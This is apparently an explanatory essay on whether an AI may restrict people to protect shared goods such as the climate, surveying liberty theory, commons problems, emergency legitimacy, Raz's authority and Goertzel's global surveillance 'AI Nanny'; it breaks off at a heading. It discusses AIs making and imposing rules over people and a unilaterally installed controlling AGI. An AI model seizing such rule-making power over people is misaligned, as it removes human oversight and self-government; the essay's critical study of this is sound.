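# Should an AI be allowed to restrict what people do for the common good?

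## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial intelligence (AI) can cap a car's speed or cut a household's electricity at peak hours to protect something people share, such as clean air or a stable climate. Whether it should be allowed to restrict people in this way, and how far, is a question for political philosophy as much as for AI governance, and most of the relevant ideas predate computers.

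*Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021), approaches the question through a story, which Ritter (2022) retells in a review of the book titled *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*. A fighter for a green future, whom some would call an eco-terrorist, leaves prison after twenty years and is delighted to find that his side has won and that humankind and nature are safe. But he then learns that smart technology now directly controls and manipulates human behaviour to prevent a climate catastrophe, and that the green world has become one big prison. The book's title comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people without a strong central government would lead brutal and miserable lives. He called that government Leviathan, after a biblical sea monster. A green Leviathan would be a similar authority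 in charge of the climate.

In a later essay, *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) describes a starker version of the scenario, in which an AI governs the earth because humans, left free, would destroy it. He calls this science fiction and says it is of no immediate concern in that form. He uses it to illustrate a conflict between freedom and effective climate policy that he also finds in much milder measures. He proposes resolving the conflict through a richer idea of freedom, pursued by democratic means.

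The scenario raises the questions of whether such rule would be justified and whether people would in fact accept it. The answers can differ, because people put up with bad limits out of habit, fear or fatigue, and they sometimes fight good ones. Coeckelbergh compares the case for the green AI to the speech of the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoyevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, who argues that free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it. If the Inquisitor were right about human psychology, the subjects of a green Leviathan might be quite content, but it would still be an open question whether anyone had the right to relieve them of their free will.

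### Three roles for an AI

In this debate, an AI may have any of three roles: adviser, enforcer or rule-maker. Coeckelbergh's essay mentions examples of each, in that order: systems that predict energy needs and the effects of extreme weather, systems that help with regulation and with steering behaviour, and, as something some might propose, an AI that governs humanity outright.

In a city with dirty air, an AI acting as an adviser forecasts pollution and recommends that the council lower the speed limit on the ring road. As an enforcer, it applies the limit the council has set, through cameras or devices in the cars. As a rule-maker, like the green Leviathan, it sets the limit itself and changes it whenever its own reading of the air changes.

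An AI's actual role can differ from its official one. If the council orders a lower limit "when the air is bad" and leaves the AI to work out what counts as bad, the AI is partly making the rule it enforces. If the council approves every recommendation unread, the AI that advises it is effectively making the rules. To identify an AI's role, one has to look at who could have decided otherwise and whether they ever do.

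### How tightly a limit binds

Restrictions also differ in how much choice they leave people. Speeding is a convenient example because almost every form of influence is used on drivers.

| Degree | Example on the road | What remains of the option to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A roadside display shows drivers their speed | All of it |
| Nudge | Road crews paint the lane lines closer together before a sharp bend, so that drivers feel they are going faster than they are | All of it, though a driver may slow down without having decided to |
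| Price | An insurer charges more for fast driving that the car records | Open to anyone who pays |
| Opt-in control | The driver switches on a speed limiter | Closed until the driver switches it off |
| Mandate with an override | The law requires a limiter in every car, but a hard press on the accelerator overrules it | Open, with some effort |
| Physical prevention | The law requires a limiter that has no override | Closed |
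| Standing power to intervene | An operator can slow or stop any car from a distance, at any time | Open for as long as the operator leaves it open |

The example of the painted lines comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paternalism*, which also gives the standard definition of a nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined it as any aspect of the way choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive". A nudge changes how options are presented, whereas compulsion removes an option and a price or penalty makes it more expensive. Sunstein's later writings use the word more broadly, to include reminders, warnings and even satellite navigation, which would make the first row of the table a special case of the second.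 The two are still worth separating because a speed display gives the driver a fact to act on, while the converging lines work through an illusion.

From here on, an "imposed limit" means a rule or device that removes an option or attaches a price or penalty to it, whether or not the person affected agrees. This includes prices, mandates and physical prevention, but not information or nudges. It also excludes a speed limiter that the driver chose to switch on and can switch off again, even though it restricts her while it is on.

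The order of the table is rough. Many drivers would rather have a limiter they control than a higher insurance bill, even though the limiter is lower in the table. An ordinary speeding fine is also hard to place because it takes money from drivers, much as a price does, but someone who pays it has still broken the law. The last row differs in kind from the others. An operator with a standing power to intervene may leave every car alone for years, and during that time nobody has to drive more slowly than they would like. Whether those drivers have lost anything depends on what freedom is.

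### Three ideas of freedom

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes two questions that people often confuse, "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" An AI's role bears on the first question and the degree of restriction bears on the second, and the two vary independently. For example, an AI that makes traffic rules might only use roadside displays, while an AI that enforces an elected council's orders might lock a car's accelerator.

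A person has negative freedom to the extent that other people do not obstruct what she could otherwise do. A limiter that holds a car to 50 kilometres an hour in town, with no override, reduces the driver's negative freedom even if she has never wanted to go faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains why. If freedom meant only that nobody blocks what a person actually wants, she could become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave would be perfectly free. Defenders of the negative idea therefore count interference with anything a person might want to do.

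Theorists of negative freedom disagree about which obstacles count. On the pure view, which Garnett (2022) traces back to Hobbes in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, only physical prevention takes freedom away. A driver is then still free to speed if the car's limiter has an override or if the only deterrent is a fine. Other philosophers hold that an obstacle also reduces freedom if it makes an act harder or more expensive. Some negative theorists narrow this gap by measuring freedom by the combinations of acts open to a person. On that measure, a reliably enforced fine does reduce freedom, because the driver can no longer both speed and keep the money.

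Berlin defined coercion as deliberate interference by other human beings, and most theorists of negative liberty agree that a snowdrift across the drive makes a person unable to leave but not unfree to leave. A limiter that people designed and ordered is plainly human interference, but it is less clear whether a limit that an AI devised on its own is too. Some philosophers ask only whether the obstacle can be traced to another person's actions, and somebody did build the system and switch it on. Others ask whether anyone is morally responsible for the obstacle, which is harder to say if nobody foresaw the rule.

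Positive freedom is being in charge of oneself. The encyclopedia's example is a driver whom nobody obstructs, but who craves cigarettes and so turns towards the tobacco shop and away from the train she means to catch. She has negative freedom but lacks positive freedom. For someone who wants to drive slowly and keeps failing to, a speed limiter can increase positive freedom, most clearly if she switches it on herself. If someone else fits it against her will, that person's judgement has replaced hers. Berlin granted that coercing a person for her own good may sometimes benefit her. But he rejected the further claim that, because the limit is good for her, some truer and wiser self has already chosen it and so nobody is coercing her.

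A second sense of "positive freedom" comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and Coeckelbergh builds on it. It means being actually able to do what one has reason to value, such as living a long life or taking part in politics. In this sense, the limiter also affects other people's freedom. Parents gain some freedom if the limiter in a neighbour's car means they can now let their child cycle to school.

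The ranking of restrictions depends on which idea of freedom one applies. Coeckelbergh argues that nudges leave negative freedom intact because they coerce nobody, but damage positive freedom because they bypass a person's own reasoning. On this view, the painted lines would be more serious than their place near the top of the table suggests.

A third tradition, usually called republican, is concerned with domination. Its leading proponent is the philosopher Philip Pettit. You are dominated if you are subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves her alone. She is still not free, because everything she does depends on his continuing goodwill. Pettit also holds that interference is not domination when institutions force it to follow the avowed interests of the people it affects.

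Suppose a legislature has fixed the limiter at 50, and drivers can challenge the figure and get it changed, which is called contestability. On Pettit's view, the limiter restricts drivers every day without dominating them. Now suppose an operator, human or artificial, can reset the limiter at its own discretion and has so far left it at 200. On the same view, the operator dominates every driver on the road, even though the limiter has never slowed anyone down.

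### Harm, paternalism and shared goods

A limit can reduce freedom and still be justified. Berlin, John Stuart Mill and most of the liberal tradition accept that the law must curtail some freedom to protect the rest. The best-known test for when it may do so is the harm principle, from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). It permits society to use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Others may argue with, plead with or try to persuade someone who is about to harm only himself, but they may not compel or punish him. Mill meant the rule to cover the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties. A speed limit passes the test easily, because a speeding car can kill a pedestrian. A law requiring adults to wear seat belts is harder to justify this way, because a seat belt mainly protects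 the person wearing it.

The seat-belt law is a stock example of paternalism. On Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Autonomy here means a person's capacity and standing to run their own life by their own judgement, so the definition can cover a lie or withheld information as well as a locked door.

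The word "only" in the last condition means that legislators act paternalistically if they require speed limiters solely to protect drivers from themselves, but not if they do it to protect pedestrians, even if drivers dislike it. Most laws have both kinds of motive behind them, and Dworkin himself asks whether the condition is too strict.

Environmental limits usually fall outside the definition of paternalism. Dworkin contrasts a ban on making cigarettes, which protects smokers who knowingly accept the risk, with a rule that stops a factory from polluting the air, which protects people who never accepted it. Yet Coeckelbergh describes his green AI as ruling paternalistically. Both views have some merit, because climate restrictions largely protect the same people they restrict. An AI that keeps one person's car off the road for the sake of everyone else is preventing harm to others, but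 one that restricts humankind as a whole to save it from its own recklessness looks much more like a paternalist. The strength of the objections depends heavily on which description fits.

A stable climate is a collective good, a benefit that many people share and that each can enjoy without contributing to it. Someone who leaves the car at home bears all the inconvenience but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and a neighbour who drives gets the same share without the inconvenience. A group can therefore fail to produce a good that all its members want.

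A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. It differs from clean air because whatever one user takes is no longer there for others. A crew that catches less to preserve the stock may therefore only leave more fish for its rivals.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, which is different from ruling well or being obeyed. If the traffic lights failed at a junction, a passer-by might direct traffic well and every driver might obey, but the passer-by would still have no right to fine anyone who refused.

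## The case for limits: shared harms that free choice does not prevent

Hobbes's argument for a strong ruler applies even if people are not wicked. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that each person should be willing to give up the freedom to do whatever he likes, provided that others do too. But if nobody enforces this bargain, whoever keeps it first is at the mercy of anyone who does not, so people stay armed even though they would all prefer peace. An enforcer makes it safe for each of them to keep the bargain.

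The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its best-known environmental form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herder who adds a cow to an open pasture keeps the whole gain from selling it but shares the damage from the extra grazing with every other herder. Each herder therefore has a reason to keep adding cows until the pasture is bare. Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would make things worse, because they restrain only the conscientious and leave more grass for everyone else. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He had ordinary measures in mind, such as parking fines and taxes. Nobody has to enjoy paying tax, he pointed out, but people accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience. He also thought that such rules could make people freer, as laws against robbery do.

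Hardin wrote "majority", not "everyone". A majority can bind people who never agreed, and how much that matters depends on why they refused.

### Hockey helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic more exactly in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The paper begins with Teddy Green, an ice hockey player who had suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick. Players at the time usually skated without helmets. *Newsweek* quoted one who thought this foolish but wore no helmet because the other players didn't. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

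According to a retelling in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote by secret ballot. Schelling's original article bases the example on only one player's remark, which is weaker evidence but illustrates the point just as well.

Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If they were right, each player gained a slight edge by leaving it off, whatever his opponents did. But when everyone left it off, nobody had an edge and players still suffered head injuries. Other players feared ridicule, and a rule helps them by removing the embarrassment of choosing to be careful. Schelling observes that a helmet worn by choice may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing one that the league requires.

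Some coordination problems can be solved without compulsion. Once people expect everyone else to drive on the right or put their clocks forward, hardly anyone has a reason to do otherwise, so a clear announcement may be enough. A whaling quota is harder to maintain because each ship gains by exceeding it even if every other ship complies, and perhaps gains more in that case, since more whales are left to catch. The whalers need an enforceable contract or some other way to make each ship's restraint depend on everyone else's. Hardin's argument applies only to problems like whaling. An AI could help people choose a side of the road just by giving good advice, but advice alone would not protect the whales.

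Schelling adds two cautions. First, a necessary limit can be too strict. If most of the congestion clears when drivers leave their cars at home one day a week, requiring two days does them more harm than good. Second, a group that solves its own problem may create one for others. Racketeers enforcing a code of silence and firms organising a monopoly face the same temptation to defect as the whalers, but the public is better off if they fail to cooperate.

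### Ten people and one resource

Suppose ten people share a resource and each may use one unit of it. Using a unit benefits the user by 10 and harms each of the ten people, including the user, by 2. The user therefore gains 8 overall, but the group suffers a total harm of 20 for a benefit of only 10.

| Number of others who use a unit | Result for a person who uses one | Result for a person who abstains |
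|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −6 |
| 5 | −2 | −10 |
| 9 | −10 | −18 |

In every row, using a unit leaves a person 8 better off than abstaining. All ten people therefore use one, and each ends at −10. Each would end at 0 under a ban that everyone obeyed.

A voluntary pact could prevent some of the harm. Schelling asks how many people must restrain themselves before they are better off than if nobody had, and here the answer is six. If six abstain and four do not, the six end at −8 instead of −10. But the pact would be very hard to keep, because the four who stayed out end at +2 and have no wish to join, and any of the six could gain 8 by leaving.

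An enforced ban that applies to all ten is much easier to justify, and few restrictions on freedom have as strong a case. It leaves each of them better off by their own standards, and all ten would vote for it over having no limit. It is also not paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because it stops each person from harming the other nine and all ten have agreed to it.

The ban no longer has everyone's agreement if one person's benefit from a unit is 25 instead of 10. She might be a farmer who needs the water for her crops, while the other nine want it for their lawns. If everyone uses a unit, she ends at 25 − 20 = +5. Under the ban she ends at 0, so she votes against it. The other nine still gain 10 each from the ban, or 90 altogether, while she loses only 5. Schelling describes a similar case in which up to 90 per cent of a population could gain from joint restraint, while the remaining tenth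 would give up too much to have any interest in joining.

The nine could pay her to agree to the ban. If each pays her 1, she ends at +9 and they each end at −1, so all ten are better off than without the ban. Any total payment between 5 and 90 would also work.

A complete ban now has a drawback, however, because it blocks the farmer's unit, which produces 25 and does the group only 20 in harm. Suppose anyone may use a unit by paying 18, the harm it does to the other nine, who share the money. The farmer pays and ends up with 25 − 2 − 18 = +5. None of the others would pay 18 to water a lawn, so they abstain, and the 2 that each receives from her offsets the harm from her unit.

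| Arrangement | The farmer | Each of the other nine | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | +5 | −10 | −85 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban, with each of the nine paying her 1 | +9 | −1 | 0 |
| Price of 18 a unit, shared among the other nine | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The price leaves nobody worse off than they would be with no limit. It also requires less knowledge than a ban with compensation. Under such a ban, all ten people have a reason to claim they are the one who needs the water, and somebody has to find out who is telling the truth. With a price, people show how much they want a unit by whether they pay.

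But prices work only for people who have money. A poor farmer may need the water more than anyone and still be unable to pay 18, while a rich neighbour may pay it to water a lawn. Schelling notes that compensation is least ambiguous when gains and losses come in something people can share directly, such as money. Many limits affect things that are harder to convert into money, such as health or the ability to visit a dying parent.

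Whether the nine owe the farmer anything is also debatable. Her unit harms them by 18, and Mill's harm principle would allow a society to stop her without her consent. On that view, compensation pays her to stop doing something she had no right to do. But if her family had drawn on the water for generations before the lawns arrived, the payment would look more like a fair settlement. The figures in the tables are the same either way. A limit can therefore be justified without everyone's agreement, but its defenders then have to say who was entitled to what, and people disagree about that.

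Most environmental limits resemble the second version of the example more than the first. A fuel tax costs a rural commuter more than it costs someone who lives beside a railway station. Rural commuters who oppose the tax may understand the collective problem but object because nobody is offering to compensate them.

### The emergency argument

The ten-person example supports some kind of limit, but the limit would work equally well whether the ten people, an elected council, a king or a machine set it. In the 1970s several writers argued that only a much stronger state could impose limits in time. The political scientist William Ophuls titled a 1973 essay *Leviathan or Oblivion?* The economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), doubted that democracies could persuade people to make the necessary sacrifices. He expected harsher governments to take over, though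 he disliked the prospect. Later writers have called such views eco-authoritarian.

The physician David Shearman and the philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith went further in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007). They blamed liberal democracy itself for environmental destruction and proposed authoritarian rule by experts. They had no working example of such a government and did not claim that existing authoritarian states were doing better, because those states had embraced the same market economy.

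In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) asks when an authoritarian government could have the right to rule, rather than whether it performs better. He distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. "Foundational legitimacy" requires a government to keep its citizens safe, which includes securing food and water and being able to keep doing so. "Contingent legitimacy" requires it to use power in ways that are acceptable to the people it governs. He counts democracy and individual rights as part of contingent legitimacy because standards of acceptability have changed through history. People once cared more about a ruler's ancestry or religion.

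In normal times a government can meet both requirements. In an emergency they may conflict, and Mittiga argues that safety then comes first, because people must survive to govern themselves. He points out that democracies already act on this principle: during the COVID-19 pandemic, many of them restricted movement and banned gatherings in ways that would normally have been unacceptable. Hobbes thought that providing safety was always enough to make a government legitimate, whereas Mittiga thinks it is always necessary but enough only in extreme circumstances, if at all.

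He suggests that a government should use emergency powers only if no other viable option would work at the required speed and scale, the powers have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the crisis demands. The government must also not be the source of the danger. He therefore rejects the Chilean government's use of martial law and curfews against the 2019 protests, which its own policing had inflamed.

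If climate change met these conditions, a government might legitimately restrict meat eating, censor climate denial, bar candidates with ties to polluting industries or overturn a referendum that had rejected a carbon tax. Mittiga calls his argument a warning, not an endorsement. He says people who dislike such measures should act early enough to make them unnecessary. He also argues that a sufficiently bad climate record can make a democracy illegitimate, but that a good record cannot by itself make a fully authoritarian government legitimate.

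One difficulty is that somebody has to decide how much danger is too much. In a review of *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, where Mittiga developed the argument, Brinkmann (2025) points out that every society lives with some crime and disorder, and that its citizens should decide how much to accept. Similarly, a town could prevent nearly all traffic deaths with a speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour, but almost no town wants to. If citizens are entitled to decide how much risk is acceptable, a ruler cannot override their judgement simply by announcing that safety has failed.

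Brinkmann also notes that the argument is easiest to accept when the alternative is total collapse. A patient who will die soon unless he changes his life should obviously change it, but one who faces a moderate loss of health has to weigh that loss against other things he values. Climate change might leave people much poorer and less secure without making organised society impossible. The claim that nobody can live well without living would then give little guidance, because everyone expects to live and the dispute is about how well. Brinkmann's other example is Bangladesh, whose government may lack the power to protect its people from climate change. Mittiga's definition would seem to make that government illegitimate, which is strange because it did little to cause the threat.

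Other critics deny that climate change is the kind of emergency that justifies emergency powers. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reject the authoritarian conclusion and argue that democracies handle climate change better. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, summarises their objection as being that climate change is urgent and dangerous but neither sudden nor temporary, so legislatures have time to act. He answers with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the earth at the end of the century unless governments start work now and continue for decades. He argues that this would surely be an emergency, although it is neither sudden nor brief.

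The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that emergencies must be sudden, but a weaker answer to the worry about how long they last. Emergency powers that last for decades are in practice a new form of government, and the people living under them cannot rely on the end of the crisis to restore the old one. Even short emergencies can leave lasting damage. *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from the University of California institute IGCC, reports that natural disasters make democratic backsliding, or the erosion of a country's democratic checks, 1.5 times more likely, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures that are hard to reverse.

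Necessity is also very hard to judge in advance, as population policy shows. Hardin's 1968 essay was largely about population growth, and he believed that people would have to give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world. Mittiga and his critics agree that factors such as economic growth explain the fall better than coercion does, even in China, where the state imposed forced abortions and sterilisations. A government that accepted Hardin's reasoning would have sincerely but wrongly believed that compulsion was necessary.

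### Do authoritarian governments do better?

The emergency argument holds only if authoritarian power would produce better climate policy, and the evidence for that is poor. In Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis*, Wallace concedes that democracies are doing too little but says that authoritarian governments have, "if anything, a worse track record". Persuasion's *The Myth of Authoritarian Efficiency*, a commentary on government performance more generally, cites a large body of research, including work on environmental protection, that does not show that autocracies perform better.

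Mittiga thinks that his critics overstate the advantages of democracy. He knows of no evidence that establishes that either democracy or authoritarianism is superior, and he points out that nearly all governments have failed on climate change. Annual global emissions have grown by more than 50 per cent since 1992, when states adopted the United Nations climate convention. China, the United States and India, which do not all have the same political system, together produce 42.6 per cent of the total.

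Differences among democracies and among autocracies may matter more than the average difference between the two. Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue in *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) that fossil-fuel interests can capture climate policy in both. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that the overall rise in autocracies' emissions since 1990 came largely from countries whose rulers face few constraints. The study also finds that constraints on the ruler and fossil-fuel wealth affect climate policy in combination, so the pattern does not prove that constraints alone reduce emissions. But it is the opposite of what one would expect if checks on power were the main obstacle to climate action. Research on the subject is still limited, as *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) notes.

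This uncertainty counts against suspending democratic rights. By Mittiga's own test, anyone who wants to suspend them has to show that no other viable option remains, and that test has not been met if nobody knows whether authoritarian governments do better. An eco-authoritarian could fairly reply that existing autocracies are a poor guide to rule by disinterested experts. But without those autocracies, which provide only weak evidence, there is no evidence of how such experts would govern.

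Some critics blame a lack of democracy rather than a lack of authority. ZNetwork's *Eco-Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy* accepts the distinction between the two kinds of legitimacy but argues that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. Mittiga himself now puts his hopes in disruptive activism and in citizens' assemblies with real legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot. He grants that some people would still consider such assemblies' use of power authoritarian.

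### Users who make their own rules

Hardin's herders never talk to each other, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who did. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had looked after a common-pool resource for generations, sometimes for centuries, as well as communities that failed to.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it tied each family's use of the pasture to the hay the family could grow on its own land. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers had fought over the best spots until their cooperative drew up a list of fishing sites. Each September the fishers draw lots for a starting site, and each boat moves to the next site every day, so everybody gets a turn at the good ones. Cheating is easy to catch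 because it means taking a spot that another fisher expects to use that day.

Ostrom then asked what the long-lasting arrangements had in common and arrived at eight "design principles".

| Principle | Example from her cases |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Alanya keeps a list of eligible fishers |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Törbel's limit follows each family's supply of hay |
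| A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect | Törbel's villagers voted on the rules for their pasture |
| Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them | Alanya's fishers watch their own sites |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Guards in Japanese village forests might ask a first offender for some sake, while the worst offenders risked banishment |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's farmers run a water court that meets every week |
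| Outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise | Turkish law recognises the role of fishing cooperatives |
| For large resources, several layers of organisation | Nine irrigation communities in the Philippines jointly maintain one dam |

These communities are consistent with the case for limits, since they set many limits and punish people who break them. They are better examples of "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" than anything in Hardin's essay. But they refute the idea that users caught in a tragedy of the commons can never get out of it without an outside ruler. Hardin partly conceded this in 1998, when he wrote that he should have called his subject the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons.

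Ostrom also questioned how well an outside ruler would enforce the rule. She used a two-herder model to show that an enforcer who is badly informed about who broke the rule can make matters worse. The original ten-person example, with equal benefits, gives the same result. Suppose the fine for using a unit is 12 and the enforcer judges each person correctly nine times out of ten. Using a unit then raises a person's expected fine from 1.2 to 10.8. This increase of 9.6 exceeds the 8 the person gains from the unit, so everyone abstains, and each person loses an average of 1.2 to mistaken fines.

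If the enforcer is right only eight times out of ten, using a unit raises the expected fine by just 7.2. All ten people go back to using their units and also pay an average of 9.6 each in fines. Unless the money is returned to them, each ends at −19.6, far worse than with no rule. A heavier fine would restore obedience, but it would also take more from people who had done nothing wrong. The neighbours in Alanya can identify rule-breakers more reliably than a distant ministry could, because they can see whose boat is where.

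The atmosphere is a much harder case than a pasture. Nobody can draw a boundary around it or keep outsiders from using it, and its users are billions of strangers. The communities that Ostrom studied in detail were small, and their members usually expected to deal with each other for a long time, often across generations. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she argued that cities, regions and countries should all act on the climate at the same time, because people can build trust and learn from mistakes more easily on a smaller scale. She did not conclude that the climate needs a single world authority. Some limits will still have to cover very large populations to work, and most people subject to a limit on emissions will have had very little say in the institution that sets it, unlike villagers who can all meet to discuss a grazing rule.

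## The case for giving the power to an AI

Billions of strangers cannot watch one another's emissions the way the fishers of Alanya watch one another's boats, but perhaps an AI could watch them. In the ten-person example, fines worked when the enforcer was right nine times out of ten and backfired when the enforcer was right only eight times. An AI that combines data from electricity meters, satellite images and fuel sales might be right nine times out of ten across a whole country, which a few hundred inspectors probably could not manage.

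Machines already do some of this work. Traffic lights replaced policemen at junctions long ago, and tax offices use software to choose whom to audit, as the legal scholar Christoph Engel notes in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks AI could also help governments make better rules by simulating several versions of a rule before they adopt one, fitting it to different groups of people and adjusting it as results come in. An AI with records of crops, soil and rainfall could often tell whether somebody like the farmer in the ten-person example needed the water.

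An AI also doesn't run for election or own shares in an oil company, which matters if fossil-fuel interests can capture climate policy in both democracies and autocracies. It can apply the same rule to a minister and a cleaner. But the people who own and configure it do have careers and shares. Applying rules uniformly also means that a mistake in the program affects everyone whose case fits it, rather than the few people an official would treat unjustly by misreading a rule.

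All this suggests that an AI might set better limits, but it does not yet show that an AI could have the right to impose them.

### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how it could ever be right for one person to submit to another's will. He answered that an authority has to serve the people it directs, a view he revisited in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). His central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that someone has legitimate authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons yourself.

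Raz holds that directives should rest on the reasons of the people they govern, which he calls the dependence thesis. An AI that set each household's yearly emissions quota should therefore base it on the household's own reasons, such as protecting the climate, doing its fair share and keeping warm. If it cut quotas to enrich its owner, it would be ignoring those reasons.

Suppose that, all things considered, the household ought to emit 4 tonnes a year. Left to itself, it emits 7, because it underestimates the emissions from its flights and favours its own convenience. If the AI's quota is always within half a tonne of the right amount, the household will come closer to emitting what it should by obeying the quota than by deciding for itself.

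Raz adds that the quota should replace the household's own calculation rather than be weighed alongside it. This is the pre-emption thesis, and some arithmetic shows why it makes sense even though it sounds like blind obedience. Suppose the AI correctly judges whether a trip fits within the household's fair share 90 per cent of the time, the household does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree 34 times, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. A household that overrules the AI whenever they disagree will be right only 70 per cent of the time. It does better to overrule the AI only when the mistake is obvious, such as a quota that allows no heating in January.

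The thesis applies separately to each person and each subject. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, an AI could have authority over the emissions of most households, but not over those of a climate scientist who calculates her own share more accurately than the AI does. Its authority over emissions would not give it authority over schools.

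Knowing better is also not always enough to justify authority. As Placani explains in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting on the right reasons matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. Most people would say this is true of wiring a house but not of choosing a spouse, even if a matchmaking program would choose better.

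Whether an emissions quota leaves people free to make their own decisions depends on how the AI writes it. Under a yearly total, a family can choose between a flight to a grandmother's funeral and a warmer home in winter, while an itemised order that forbids the flight removes that choice. But a total can also be too small to leave any real choice. If each extra person in a household uses up 2 tonnes and the quota does not grow with the family, the AI in effect penalises having children, which most people would say is their own decision.

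So Raz's test could give an AI some authority over emissions, but it supports less than it seems to, because households emit too much for two different reasons. Some do not know what their share is, and some know but see no point in keeping to it while others do not. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An AI can be a theoretical authority by publishing good figures, which gives households that lack information most of what they need. Households that are waiting for others to act need a common rule with an enforcer behind it, but a parliament can supply that too, using the same figures. The AI's special advantage is its knowledge, and most problems that require a ruler have other causes than a lack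 of it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed something much closer to a green Leviathan, though his concern was dangerous technology, not the climate. He described it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the point at which machines would improve so quickly that nobody could foresee what followed. Goertzel wants to delay it until people understand how to make it go well. His Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence, able to handle every kind of intellectual task. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots.

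He gives it strict limits. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its original goals and against rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up.

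The most interesting limit is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This gives people some protection, but the Nanny relies on its own prediction of what they would oppose instead of a vote, and the limit doesn't protect an unpopular minority. The limit would also make the Nanny useless to an eco-authoritarian, because it would be very reluctant to impose meat rationing if a strong majority would reject it, even if rationing were badly needed to protect the climate.

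Goertzel's argument has five premises. The first three are that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, that small groups are gaining the means to do ever greater damage, and that humans are becoming less able to monitor the danger. The fourth is that building a Nanny is much easier than building a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The fifth is that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He calls the first four likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement.

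Goertzel's claim that a Nanny would be easier to build is the most disputed. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny would not do. That would avoid one difficulty, but someone would still have to specify the goals correctly, which he admits is a tough problem with no perfect solution.

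He also rejects the worry that an AI would become a tyrant. He says that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a law about intelligent systems. He may be right that a machine need not become greedy, but even a machine without greed can do great harm by pursuing a badly stated goal. Either way, whether AI systems keep within their instructions is an empirical question.

Goertzel admits that installing the AI Nanny would take either unusual cooperation between the great powers or one party acting without anyone else's permission. He replies with just "Oops" to the objection that people might notice a fatal flaw only after switching it on. He calls the scenario odious, compares it to government, and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious. The strength of his case therefore depends on how dangerous the world would be without a Nanny.

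### Bostrom's vulnerable world

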